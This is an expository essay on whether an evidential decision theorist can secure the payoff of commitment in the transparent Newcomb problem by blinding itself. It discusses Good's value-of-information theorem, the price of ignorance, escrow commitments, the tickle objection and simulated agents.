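# Can evidential decision theory match commitment by choosing not to know?

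## What do evidential decision theory, commitment and self-blinding mean?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. The standard advice is to pick the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Philosophers disagree about which probabilities to use. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent uses the probability of each outcome conditional on performing the act, so an act can score well either by causing good outcomes or by being evidence of them. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent holds fixed whatever the act cannot influence and counts only the act's effects. This difference usually doesn't affect which act is best, but it matters a lot when somebody has predicted what the agent will do.

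Suppose an agent that follows EDT is on its way to a room with two glass boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, depending on a predictor who studied the agent yesterday and is right 99% of the time. She put the million in only if she expected that the agent, on seeing it, would leave the $1,000 behind. The agent knows that once it can see into the boxes it will take both, whatever they contain. It also knows that the predictor has very probably worked this out, so it expects the second box to be empty. Last week, before the predictor studied it, the agent would have bound itself to take only the second box if it could have. It does have a blindfold. If it can't see into the boxes, it will reason differently when it reaches them and may well take only the second. The question is whether wearing the blindfold can get the agent the money that binding itself would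 have.

### The standard problem, with one box closed

The glass boxes are a variant of a better-known case. The physicist William Newcomb invented the original in 1960, according to Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In Newcomb's problem the box with the $1,000 is transparent and the other box is opaque. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). The predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted one-boxing, and has left it empty if she predicted two-boxing. Then she has gone away. The payoffs are:

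| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the two theories in a common form that shows exactly where they part. Let *A* be an act, and let *K* be a way things might stand with everything the act cannot influence. Here *K* is either "full" or "empty", and *A* and *K* together fix the payoff *u*(*A*, *K*). Then the value of an act is

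EDT: V(*A*) = the sum over *K* of Pr(*K* | *A*) × *u*(*A*, *K*)

CDT: U(*A*) = the sum over *K* of Pr(*K*) × *u*(*A*, *K*)

When an act has uncertain effects, both formulas need a further sum over those effects, but that sum is the same in both theories and doesn't matter in this problem. The theories differ only over the "| *A*". An agent that follows EDT estimates how likely the box is to be full given that it takes one box, and separately given that it takes two. An agent that follows CDT uses a single probability for both acts, because neither act can change what is in the box.

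With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the EDT sums are:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So the EDT agent takes one box. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) mistakenly gives the expected payoff of one-boxing as $999,000, but a 99% accurate predictor makes it $990,000. One-boxing also comes out ahead with less accurate predictors. Schwarz uses 95% accuracy and gets £950,000 for one-boxing against £51,000 for two-boxing, and one-boxing has the higher expected payoff at any accuracy above 50.05%.

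Let *p* be the CDT agent's probability that the box is full. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so the agent does not need to know how accurate the predictor is.

Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, defends two-boxing on the grounds that he would have been $1,000 poorer had he taken only one box. He also reports the taunt behind the paper's title, that one-boxers have their millions and two-boxers do not. Two-boxers usually reply that those who found an empty box never had a million to take, so they are not at fault for leaving without one.

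One argument for two-boxing is especially relevant to the blindfold. Schwarz imagines that the agent has a friend who helped prepare the boxes and knows what is in them. The friend will signal whether the agent would do better to take one box or both. Because the signal will be "both" whether or not the million is there, the agent can predict it without looking. Schwarz concludes that the agent ought to act on the advice even if the friend does not exist. The EDT agent still takes one box, though it knows what a fully informed adviser would tell it to do. But if the friend told it whether the million was there, it would take both.

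### When the agent can see the million

In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent has that information because both boxes are transparent. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023), the predictor fills the second box if and only if she predicts that the agent would take only that box upon seeing it full.

An EDT agent conditions on everything it has observed as well as on the act. If it sees that the box is full, the probability that the box is full is 1 whether it takes one box or both, so the act is no longer evidence about the contents. Its expected payoff is then $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,001,000 for taking both. If it sees that the box is empty, the expected payoffs are $0 and $1,000. In either case it takes both boxes, as the CDT agent does.

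This assumes that the agent gives each act some chance of happening, because conditional probabilities are undefined for an act the agent is certain it will not perform. Yudkowsky and Soares state the same condition.

The EDT agent makes no mistake here by its own standards, since taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more to it whatever it sees. But it predictably takes both boxes even when it sees a full one, and the predictor acts on that. The agent therefore finds an empty box 99% of the time and wins $11,000 on average. Letting the agent see inside the box is the only change from the closed-box version, where it did so well, and it now does as badly as a CDT agent.

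The predictor's rule needs careful wording. In some versions of the transparent problem, the predictor predicts whether the agent will take one box, with no mention of what the agent sees. MacDermott and colleagues point out that this can make the problem incoherent. If an agent resolves to take one box if and only if the million is absent, every prediction is wrong, however skilled the predictor. Asking instead how the agent would respond to one particular sight avoids this difficulty, because that question has an answer before anyone fills a box. The wording matters much more for a blindfolded agent, because it never sees a full box.

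### An agent that needs no device

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT), a newer theory, as an improvement on both of the others. An agent that follows it takes one box in either version without binding or blinding itself. The FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a procedure, like a program, and asks which output would be best wherever that procedure is run or predicted, including in the predictor's model of the agent. In the standard problem, it calculates the same expected amounts as the EDT agent, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. In the transparent problem, it chooses differently from the EDT agent because it does not condition on what it sees. When it sees a full box, it considers what would happen if its procedure responded to full boxes by taking both, and concludes that the predictor would most likely have foreseen this and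 left the box empty. So it takes only the full box and leaves the $1,000 it can see in the other. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people find this strange, and that they lack a worked-out method for saying what else would be different if a fixed procedure had given a different output. They defend FDT mainly by pointing out that agents who follow it end up richer.

### Policies, commitment and blinding

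A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each thing the agent might observe. The transparent problem has two possible observations and two acts, so there are four policies. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about how the agent would respond to a full box, the policies have the following expected payoffs.

| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
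| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |

MacDermott and colleagues give the $990,010 and $11,000 figures, and the other two follow from the same assumptions. The extra $10 in the highest figure comes from the 1% of cases in which the predictor errs and leaves the box empty. In those cases, an agent with the best policy takes the $1,000, whereas an agent that always takes one box gets nothing.

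An EDT agent that ranked these policies before seeing anything would put them in this order. But EDT has the agent choose an act rather than a policy. It chooses when it gets to the boxes, based on what it then knows, and by that time each act prescribed by the policy in the third row looks best. MacDermott and colleagues show that a modified EDT, in which the agent picks a whole policy and does not condition on its observations, leads to one-boxing in the transparent problem too. Evidential reasoning is therefore compatible with getting the million, and the EDT agent loses it because it reasons evidentially after it has looked.

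An agent has two obvious ways to protect itself from this without adopting a different decision theory. It can prevent its later reasoning from affecting what it does, or it can limit the information available to that reasoning.

Commitment, or binding, is a step that guarantees the agent will follow a chosen policy, whatever it later prefers. The agent might sign a contract with a ruinous penalty for deviating, or use a machine that takes the box on its behalf. In the transparent problem, committing to the policy in the top row before the predictor makes her prediction raises an EDT agent's expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010, so the chance to commit is worth $979,010 to it. A CDT agent gains the same amount and would also commit, because committing that early causes the predictor to expect one-boxing.

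Self-blinding is preventing oneself from learning something before a choice, while leaving the choice itself open. A blindfolded agent can still take both boxes, but the hope is that it won't want to. Since it doesn't know whether the box is full, its act is again evidence about the contents, and its calculation looks like the one for the standard problem, which favours taking one box. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that an EDT agent would therefore even pay for the blindfold.

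Commitment removes a later choice, while blinding changes what that choice is based on. Ulysses' voyage past the Sirens has an example of each. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't act on what he wanted when he heard the song. The crew could still steer for the rocks, but wax in their ears kept them from hearing the song that would have made them want to.

A CDT agent that is bound to one-boxing early enough will do as well as any other agent. If the contents are merely hidden from it, it will still take both boxes, because it prefers both by $1,000 at every value of *p*, and hiding the contents only changes *p*. Commitment therefore works on any agent, whatever its reasons, while self-blinding helps only if the agent's decision theory would lead it to choose well without seeing the contents and the predictor responds to that choice.

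Isaacs and Levinstein treat blinding as second-best to commitment. Their agent knows that its later self, if informed, will make a choice that the agent now regards as a mistake. The agent would prefer to commit its later self to one-boxing, but if it can't, it keeps its later self uninformed.

The question of whether such an agent loses anything by doing this took its present form in "Two New Newcomb Variants", a post by the user eva_ on the forum LessWrong, dated 14 November 2022 on the forum's index page *Newcomb's Problem*. In the comments, eva_ argued that in a game with four boxes, an EDT agent able to blind itself but unable to force a commitment would choose to go partly blind. Another reader objected that it was unfair to give the EDT agent a blindfold and the CDT agent nothing.

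## Why would an evidential decision theorist pay not to look?

People usually want to know more before they choose, since they can act on what they learn if it helps and ignore it if it doesn't. In a three-page note from 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent never lowers its expected utility by getting free information before it chooses. An EDT agent that would pay to avoid free information seems to be a counterexample.

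Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces Good's question to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who asked in 1957 why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Good answered that the better-informed choice does at least as well in expectation. Torsell finds a forerunner of this answer in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s in two manuscript pages that he never published.

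### Good's theorem

Suppose the agent must choose one act from a fixed list, and can first learn the answer to some question at no cost. Let *E* be a possible answer, Pr(*E*) its probability, and *u*(*A* | *E*) the expected utility of act *A* if the answer is *E*. An agent that chooses now must pick one act to cover every answer, while an agent that looks first can pick a different act for each. The two options have these values:

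Choose now: the maximum over *A* of [the sum over *E* of Pr(*E*) × *u*(*A* | *E*)]

Look first: the sum over *E* of Pr(*E*) × [the maximum over *A* of *u*(*A* | *E*)]

To prove the theorem, let *A*\* be the act that the agent would choose now. *A*\* is still available if the agent looks first, so the best act given any answer is at least as good as *A*\* given that answer. Since this is true for each answer, it is also true on average, so the average of the maxima is at least as great as the maximum of the averages. The two are equal only if a single act is best whatever the answer, in which case the information makes no difference to what the agent should do.

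Schwarz gives the same proof in a 2021 blog post, *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, but the sentence just before "QED" accidentally reverses the inequality. The rest of the post relies on the correct version.

Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* illustrates the theorem with a bet on a horse called Red Rum. The bet gains the agent $1 if the horse wins and costs it $1 otherwise. Suppose the agent gives the horse an even chance, so betting and not betting both have an expected value of zero. A tipster, who is as likely to forecast a win as a loss, offers a free tip. A favourable forecast would raise the agent's probability of a win to 70%, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 30%. If the agent listens, it will bet only after a favourable forecast, when the bet is worth $0.40, so listening is worth $0.20. The tip might still mislead the agent, but the theorem concerns only what the agent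 should expect beforehand.

The proof assumes, among other things, that the information is free in a broad sense. For Ahmed and Salow, this means that getting it takes no money or time and doesn't require giving up other opportunities. Schwarz gives the example of a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. The reader may sensibly refuse to see a plot summary that reveals the villain, because knowing the villain would spoil the novel.

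In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms points out that getting the information must not change what the agent is trying to find out. He recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and is sure that it is dry because he has already lit it to check. Skyrms adds that the agent must expect to reason properly after learning the information. Ulysses is right to avoid hearing the Sirens, because he expects their song to make him stop believing that the rocks are dangerous.

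None of this explains why the EDT agent refuses to look. Looking into the opaque box is free and doesn't change its contents. Unlike Ulysses, the agent isn't afraid of being deceived. After looking, it would have a true belief about the contents and would choose exactly as EDT requires.

### The price of ignorance

Isaacs and Levinstein describe a case they call Optional Newcomb, which uses the same boxes as the standard problem. Before the agent chooses, the experimenters tell it that they will reveal whether the closed box contains the million unless it pays them $1. The agent then takes one box or both. The predictor put the million in the closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. She reliably predicts both this choice and whether the agent will pay.

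In Schwarz's version, Newcomb Revelation, the agent is ignorant by default but may look inside the opaque box before choosing. The predictor knew about this offer and took the agent's response into account. Skyrms had used much the same case to show that Good's theorem fails for EDT.

The agent can reason backward from its last choice. If it knows what is in the box, it will take both boxes, as in the transparent problem. If it doesn't know, it will take one, as in the standard problem. Looking therefore has an expected payoff of $11,000, and staying ignorant has one of $990,000. The agent would pay any amount up to the difference, $979,000, to stay ignorant. Isaacs and Levinstein price the blindfold at $1, which leaves the agent with an expected $989,999.

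Ignorance has no value of its own in this calculation, as a table of all four combinations makes clear.

| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Looks | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Stays ignorant | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The two rows are identical, so an agent that looked and then took only the closed box, whatever it had seen, would do as well as one that never looked. But the EDT agent knows it won't do this, so the top left cell isn't available to it. It pays to move from the top right cell to the bottom left one. Binding its later self to one-boxing instead would save it only the dollar.

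The price depends on the predictor's accuracy. If she is right with probability *r*, staying ignorant is worth *r* × $1,000,000 and looking is worth $1,001,000 − *r* × $1,000,000, so the agent would pay up to

*r* × $2,000,000 − $1,001,000.

Skyrms assumes only that the probability of a correct prediction is above 60%. At 60%, the agent would still pay up to $199,000. The amount falls to zero at 50.05%, the accuracy at which an EDT agent stops one-boxing in the standard problem. Below that, the agent would take both boxes even without looking, so it would have no reason to pay for the blindfold.

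### Where the proof breaks down

Good's proof uses a single probability for each answer, Pr(*E*), whether the agent looks or not. Schwarz rewrites the proof without taking this for granted. For an EDT agent, which conditions on whatever it is about to do, the two values become:

Stay ignorant: the maximum over *A* of [the sum over *E* of Pr(*E* | stay ignorant and do *A*) × *u*(*A* | *E*)]

Look first: the sum over *E* of Pr(*E* | look) × [the maximum over *A* of *u*(*A* | *E*)]

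These are still a maximum of averages and an average of maxima, but they may now be averages with different weights. For Good's conclusion to follow, Schwarz requires that

Pr(*E* | stay ignorant and do *A*) = Pr(*E* | look), for every act *A* and every answer *E*.

He also requires that an act's prospects, given the answer, be the same whether or not the agent has learned it. The crime novel fails this test because a reader who knows the ending enjoys the book less. Newcomb Revelation passes because a full box is worth the same whether or not the agent has looked inside.

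Newcomb Revelation violates the requirement that the answers be equally probable whether or not the agent looks. If the agent stays ignorant and takes one box, the probability that the box is full is 99%. If it looks, the probability is 1%, because looking leads to two-boxing and the predictor will very probably have foreseen that. An agent that looks can choose the best act for each answer, as Good supposed, but it will probably learn that the box is empty. Choosing the best act gains it $1,000, which is far less than it loses in expectation because the box is less likely to be full.

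Schwarz shows how far wrong Good's original formula can go here. Suppose the agent is sure that it will refuse to look and then take one box. Its probability that the box is full is then 99%. If we put that figure into the formula for looking first, the result is

0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000,

which is $1,000 better than staying ignorant. But the agent arrived at the 99% by assuming that it wouldn't look, so it can't use that figure to work out what would happen if it did. The correct value is $11,000.

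The $991,000 figure would be correct if the predictor had studied how the agent behaves in the standard problem and had no idea that anyone would offer it a look. She would then have predicted one-boxing and very probably filled the box, and the agent's decision to look would be no evidence that she hadn't. An EDT agent would look, take both boxes, and expect $1,000 more than if it had stayed ignorant. So it matters that the predictor is also accurate about agents who are offered a look, as Skyrms, Schwarz, and Isaacs and Levinstein all stipulate in their cases.

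Good worked within the decision theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, in which the probabilities of the states of the world don't depend on the agent's act, so one might object that he never meant his theorem to cover EDT. Skyrms explains the failure in roughly this way, since EDT uses conditional probabilities where Savage uses unconditional ones. Schwarz replies that EDT can fit Savage's framework if we choose the states carefully. The states can be "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong" instead of "full" and "empty". Their probabilities are then 99% and 1% whichever act the agent performs, and the expected payoffs are still $990,000 and $11,000.

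Schwarz concedes that this version of the problem arguably breaks another of Good's assumptions, that once the act and the state are fixed, the answer makes no difference to the payoff. For example, if the agent takes both boxes and the prediction is right, the box can't be full. But he thinks the formula for looking first is a separate problem, because Good never derived it by evaluating the act of looking as Savage's theory would.

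Skyrms takes the refusal of information further. Some defenders of EDT, including Richard Jeffrey and Ellery Eells, have suggested that a rational agent should choose an act only if the act still looks best once the agent takes into account that it is about to perform it. They hoped that this would stop EDT agents from one-boxing. An agent that knows it is about to take one box might already have all the relevant evidence about the prediction, so the act itself would add none and taking both boxes would look better by $1,000.

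Skyrms doubts that this information would make the act irrelevant, but he grants the point for the sake of argument and asks why an EDT agent should recalculate. Recalculating is another way of using free information, and this agent expects to do worse if it has a policy of using free information. It therefore has the same reason not to recalculate as it has not to look in the box.

### The causal decision theorist's answer

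A CDT agent in Optional Newcomb would not pay the dollar to avoid looking. It will take both boxes whether or not it looks, so looking neither helps nor hurts it. Good's two quantities are equal here because the same act is best whatever the agent would see.

From the CDT agent's point of view, the EDT agent wastes $1,001, the $1 fee plus the $1,000 it leaves behind. Some philosophers also argue that turning down evidence in this way is irrational. The EDT agent would reply that 99% of the agents who pay the fee and take one box find $1 million in it.

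The CDT agent is indifferent to the blindfold even if it is offered before the predictor makes up her mind, when putting it on could still influence the prediction. The predictor would work out that this agent takes both boxes whether or not it can see, so she would very probably leave the box empty either way. The agent therefore expects $11,000 with or without the blindfold. It would bind itself to one-boxing at that earlier time, however, because a contract to take one box would be worth $979,000 to it.

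The EDT agent will pay $979,000 for the blindfold whether the offer comes before or after the prediction, because in both cases staying ignorant leads it to take one box, which is evidence that the million is there.

### Does free information ever hurt a causal decision theorist?

Skyrms thought that Good's theorem, having failed for EDT, could be saved for CDT. The theorem carries over easily to versions of CDT in which the act and the state of the world together fix the outcome, because these are close to Savage's theory. Skyrms wanted to cover acts with uncertain effects as well. He takes the states *K* to be the causal preconditions of the decision, described fully enough that the act and the state together fix the chance of each consequence *C*. The expected utility of an act is then

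U(*A*) = the sum over *K* of Pr(*K*) × [the sum over *C* of Pr(*C* | *A* and *K*) × *u*(*C*, *A*, *K*)].

Skyrms shows that Good's proof works if learning the answer changes nothing inside the square brackets. The answer must not affect how much the agent values any consequence, which is a precise way of saying that the information is free. It also must not affect the chance of a consequence given the act and the state, so the agent can learn from it only which state it is in. Skyrms argues that this second condition must hold if the states are described properly, and he concludes that Good's theorem holds for the most general form of CDT.

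Schwarz finds the argument hand-wavy, and he gives two cases in which a CDT agent would rather not have free information. In one, called Rain, the agent will choose between a black box and a white box, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has already filled the boxes. If she expected the agent to look, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If she expected it not to look, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. The agent thinks the two predictions are equally likely. If it doesn't look, it will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If it looks, it will become confident that she expected this and take the black box. But looking can't affect what is in the boxes, so before it looks, the agent still gives the black box only an even chance of containing $1. It therefore values looking at $0.50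 and not looking at $1, and would pay up to $0.50 to avoid looking.

The weather is irrelevant in Rain, because the agent changes its mind on discovering that it has looked. Skyrms requires that looking not affect the state, and that condition is met here. But his formula also assumes that the agent's later beliefs depend only on the answer, and in Rain the agent also learns something about itself.

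Schwarz's other case, Middle Knowledge, raises a different difficulty. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes the agent would take if it had no evidence favouring either, and put $1 in that box. Someone who saw this hands the agent a note naming the box, and the agent is 90% confident that the note is correct. If the agent reads the note, it will follow it and can expect only $0.90, whereas if it doesn't read the note, it can expect the full dollar, because the psychologist will have foreseen whichever box it picks.

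Good's formula undervalues ignorance here. Before deciding, the agent may value each box at only $0.50, because it doesn't know which one the psychologist chose. The formula would then value choosing blind at $0.50, although the agent expects to get $1. Schwarz points out that this mismatch can't arise with EDT, because an EDT agent treats taking a box as evidence that the dollar is in it.

These cases show that Skyrms's conclusion is too general and that EDT agents aren't the only ones that may pay to avoid information. They don't change what the CDT agent does in Optional Newcomb, where two-boxing is best whatever it believes. Maher (1990), in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, similarly finds that a CDT agent that knows it will follow CDT later may turn down a free observation when the act of observing is evidence of something it doesn't cause, as looking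 out of the window is in Rain. Maher adds that the agent never has reason to turn down such an observation if it can control its own future choices. Likewise, the EDT agent in Optional Newcomb could let the experimenters tell it what is in the box if it could rely on itself to take one box anyway.

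## Can the agent stay blind without committing itself?

In the comments on *Two New Newcomb Variants*, a reader suspected that self-blinding is itself a kind of commitment. An agent that can't trust itself to take one box after looking might be equally unable to trust itself not to look. If it needs a guarantee that it won't look, then an agent that can't commit can't use self-blinding. The post's author, eva_, replied that the agent in the four-box game doesn't precommit to anything and does what it thinks best at every step, and the reader agreed.

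### Repeated chances to peek

To see whether the same answer works with two boxes, suppose the agent wears a blindfold that it can lift at any time. It stands in front of the boxes for an hour and then chooses. The predictor is equally accurate about agents that peek and agents that don't.

In the last minute, the agent compares the same amounts as in Optional Newcomb. Staying blind is worth $990,000 and peeking is worth $11,000, so it doesn't peek. A minute earlier, it can predict that choice, so staying blind and peeking are worth the same amounts as before. The same reasoning applies at every earlier minute, so the agent never wants to peek, even though it could at any time during the hour.

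The argument depends on the predictor having anticipated these chances. Suppose the agent finds a hole in the blindfold and is sure that she knew nothing about it. Peeking is then worth $991,000, like any look that she didn't foresee, and the agent will peek. But it has to be very sure. Let *d* be the probability that she foresaw the peek. If the agent peeks, the probability that the box is full is 0.99 − 0.98 × *d*, and peeking is worth

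$991,000 − *d* × $980,000.

This is more than $990,000 only if *d* is below 1 in 980. If the agent thinks the chance that she foresaw the peek is higher than that, it won't look through the hole.

A bare promise to take one box is much less stable. Suppose the agent has no blindfold and promises itself before the prediction to take only the second box. If it then sees the million, it gains $1,000 by breaking the promise, so an EDT agent that cares only about money breaks it. The predictor knows this, so the promise leaves the agent's expected winnings at $11,000.

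The promise would work if the agent attached a penalty to it. In *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, Drescher (2022) has the agent put $1,001 in escrow before it sees the boxes and get the money back only if it takes one box. If the second box is full, taking both leaves the agent with $999,999, a dollar less than taking one. If the second box is empty, taking both loses it a dollar and taking one loses it nothing. So the agent takes one box whatever it sees.

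*Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (Schwarz) describes a stricter kind of commitment, which turns the agent's future self into an automaton that executes the plan without deciding anything. The blindfolded agent still decides, because it compares taking one box with taking two, using the beliefs and goals it has at the time, and finds that taking one is better.

### Planning around the later self

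Drescher considers three ways an agent might approach a series of choices. A myopic agent picks whichever plan looks best now, without asking whether it will carry the plan out. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will later do after each option and chooses only among plans it will follow. A resolute agent settles on a plan and carries it out even if it later prefers to do something else.

These agents would behave differently in Optional Newcomb, where it costs $1 to keep the contents hidden. The myopic agent values looking and then taking one box at $990,000, a dollar more than paying not to see the contents. So it looks, but then takes both boxes. The resolute agent also looks, but it sticks to its plan and takes one box, so it doesn't need hidden contents or an escrow account. The sophisticated agent knows that it won't take one box after looking, so it rules that plan out. Its best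 remaining plan is to pay the dollar and take one box without looking.

An EDT agent can be sophisticated without changing its decision theory, because predicting its own later choices is part of estimating what each option is worth. To be resolute, it would have to take one box while expecting $1,000 more from taking both, which EDT forbids. Self-blinding never requires this, because the blindfolded agent still prefers the act it planned when it reaches the boxes.

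Drescher was unsure whether sophisticated choice recommends the escrow. In the cases Drescher had read about, the likely payoffs at the last stage didn't depend on what the agent had done earlier. If the agent reasons backward from a last stage at which the contents are already settled, handing over $1,001 looks like a bad idea. But an EDT agent has no reason to treat the contents as settled when it hasn't seen them. It asks how likely the box is to be full if it hands over the money, and how likely if it doesn't. Isaacs and Levinstein's agent reasons this way about paying the dollar, and the same reasoning applies to the escrow.

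### When the news gets through anyway

So far the agent has controlled what it learns. Suppose instead that a bystander may call out the contents, with probability *x*, and that the predictor can foresee whether this will happen. The blindfold is then worth less, because the agent's expected winnings fall to

$990,000 − *x* × $979,000,

or by $9,790 for each percentage point of risk. An agent bound to one-boxing has no such problem, since it will take one box whatever anybody shouts. If the predictor couldn't foresee the interruption, it does the blindfolded agent no harm. The box is very probably full already, and the agent takes both.

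A hint is much less dangerous than a clear view of the boxes. Suppose a friend, who is right 99% of the time whatever the agent is about to do, whispers that the box is full. If the agent takes one box, the probability that the friend is right is about 99.99%, and one-boxing is worth $999,898. If the agent takes both, the friend's word and the predictor's record cancel out, so the probability of a full box is 50% and two-boxing is worth $501,000. The agent therefore still takes one box, and it would do the same if the friend whispered that the box was empty. It would switch to taking both only if the friend were wrong less than about once in 99,000 times.

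The agent must also blind itself before it sees what is in the boxes. The agent in *Two New Newcomb Variants* worries about this, and eva_ points out that it has to learn the rules of the game before it sees the contents. Drescher's escrow has the same requirement. Once the agent has seen the contents, it no longer wants to be blind to them. If it has seen a full box, for example, it expects $1,001,000 from taking both, and it would refuse to have the memory erased even for free.

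An agent might try to prepare for problems it hasn't been told about yet. Schwarz considers binding oneself in advance to take one box in any Newcomb problem, and objects that this could just as easily backfire. He describes a case called Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon puts the million in the box only for agents that would take *both* boxes in Newcomb's problem. An agent that has bound itself to one-box in Newcomb's problem gets $1,000 from the demon, while an agent disposed to two-box gets $1,001,000. A general habit of not looking inside boxes faces the same objection, because some other predictor might reward agents that look.

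If the agent can't avoid seeing what is in the boxes, it might arrange beforehand to forget it. For example, it could take a pill that stops it from forming memories for the next few minutes. But while the agent still knows the contents, it wants its later self to take both boxes, and it can gain $1,000 by writing the contents on its hand. The pill therefore works only if something also stops the agent from leaving itself a message, and that would be a commitment in the ordinary sense. An accidental trace, such as an unexplained good mood, matters less because, like the friend's whisper, it would have to be almost conclusive to change what the agent does.

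### The tickle objection

A blindfold doesn't stop the agent from learning about itself. Jeffrey and Eells thought that an EDT agent with enough self-knowledge would take both boxes even in the standard problem, and if they are right, the blindfold is useless. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates their idea with an agent that feels a tickle in its little finger if and only if the million is in the box. Once the agent knows whether it feels the tickle, its choice gives it no further evidence about the contents, and taking both boxes is better by $1,000.

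Real agents have no such tickle, but Eells argued that they have something that does the same job. He assumed that whatever allows the predictor to foresee a rational agent's choice must affect that choice through the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent that knows its own beliefs and desires would then know everything relevant to the prediction. Huttegger calls a fact of this kind about the agent's own attitudes a "metatickle". If *T* is the metatickle, then

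Pr(full | take one box and *T*) = Pr(full | take both boxes and *T*).

An agent in this position takes both boxes while blindfolded. The predictor expects it to, so the agent wins $11,000 on average with or without the blindfold. Skyrms points out that an EDT agent would have reason to avoid this self-knowledge, but that doesn't help if the knowledge comes simply from thinking the choice through, which would make it another case of news the agent gets without seeking it.

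The self-knowledge would have to be very thorough. Let *g* be the difference between the two probabilities in the equation above. One-boxing beats two-boxing by

*g* × $1,000,000 − $1,000.

Without a metatickle, *g* is 0.98. The agent switches to two-boxing only if *g* falls below 0.001, so self-knowledge would have to remove nearly all of the connection between the act and the contents.

Deliberation may not get this far. Huttegger describes a model by Skyrms in which an undecided agent becomes more confident that it will perform whichever act currently looks better, which at first is one-boxing. But as the agent becomes surer of what it will do, it would learn less from its act, and *g* shrinks. When *g* reaches 0.001, the two acts are equally good and deliberation stops, with the agent almost sure that it will take one box. It ends up certain of taking both only if it was already close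 to certain of that at the start.

Huttegger objects that a tie between two acts is no reason to stop thinking, since the agent may still have more to learn about itself. In his model, the agent keeps learning and *g* keeps shrinking. An agent that was heading towards one-boxing eventually becomes certain that it will take both boxes. This follows from the assumption that deliberation eventually uncovers all the evidence the act would provide, which Huttegger doesn't think always holds.

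The main reply to the tickle objection is that the predictor may know more about how the agent decides than the agent does. The agent's act would then still be evidence about the predictor's prediction, however carefully the agent had examined its motives. Huttegger accepts that an agent can believe this without being irrational, and that such an agent may take one box. But he thinks the agent is in an uncomfortable position, because it must suppose that something other than its beliefs, desires and accepted decision rule is influencing its choice. Lewis granted that if full rationality includes self-knowledge, no fully rational agent could face a Newcomb problem, and he asked what a partly rational agent ought to do. Huttegger answers that we should compare decision theories at their best, as guides for agents that can follow them.

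In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a discussion of a chapter by Arif Ahmed, Schwarz denies that rational agents need to know their own desires. EDT requires an agent to choose the best act given its actual beliefs and desires, which it could do consistently without being able to say what they are. He also doubts that deliberation can supply the missing knowledge in time, because the act stops being news to the agent only once it has made up its mind.

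This seems enough to save the blindfold for many agents, since the predictor needs only a slight advantage over the agent's self-knowledge. If *g* is as low as 0.01, one-boxing is still better by $9,000. But her 99% accuracy doesn't guarantee even this advantage. She might be that accurate using only facts the agent also knows, such as that it follows EDT and will be wearing a blindfold. In that case Eells's argument succeeds, and the blindfold is worth nothing.

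Poor self-knowledge can also hurt an EDT agent. The forum post *Smoking Lesion Steelman* imagines robots that can't observe their own motives. Half of them enjoy smoking, which is worth 10 units of utility to them, and the other half slightly dislike it. A hunter destroys every robot that enjoys smoking, whether or not it smokes, and a destroyed robot loses 100 units. If a robot that enjoys smoking follows EDT, it will hardly ever smoke, because smoking would be evidence that the hunter is after it. It gives up the pleasure without becoming any safer. The post concedes that this is a bad way to design an agent.

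### An agent that may be a simulation

An agent can also be uncertain about its own situation without having arranged to be. *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, suggests one way this could happen. An agent could base its choice on anything it knows, such as whether the number of letters in some childhood memories is odd or even, so Aaronson concludes that a reliable predictor would have to run a simulation detailed enough to be a copy of the agent. An agent standing in front of the boxes then couldn't tell whether it was the original or the copy. This isn't true of every predictor, because a predictor could predict a straightforward EDT agent just by knowing its decision theory. But the agent may not be able to rule out that the predictor used a simulation.

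Drescher applies this idea to the transparent problem. A perfect predictor runs the agent twice, showing it a full box in one simulation and an empty box in the other. The predictor fills the real box if the agent takes one box both times, and leaves it empty if the agent takes both boxes both times. If the two choices differ, she needs a default, and Drescher leans towards leaving the box empty. Two of the three agents are simulated, and none can tell which it is, so Drescher puts the probability of being a simulation at two thirds. The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions, the two main rival principles for reasoning about one's place among several observers, agree on this figure.

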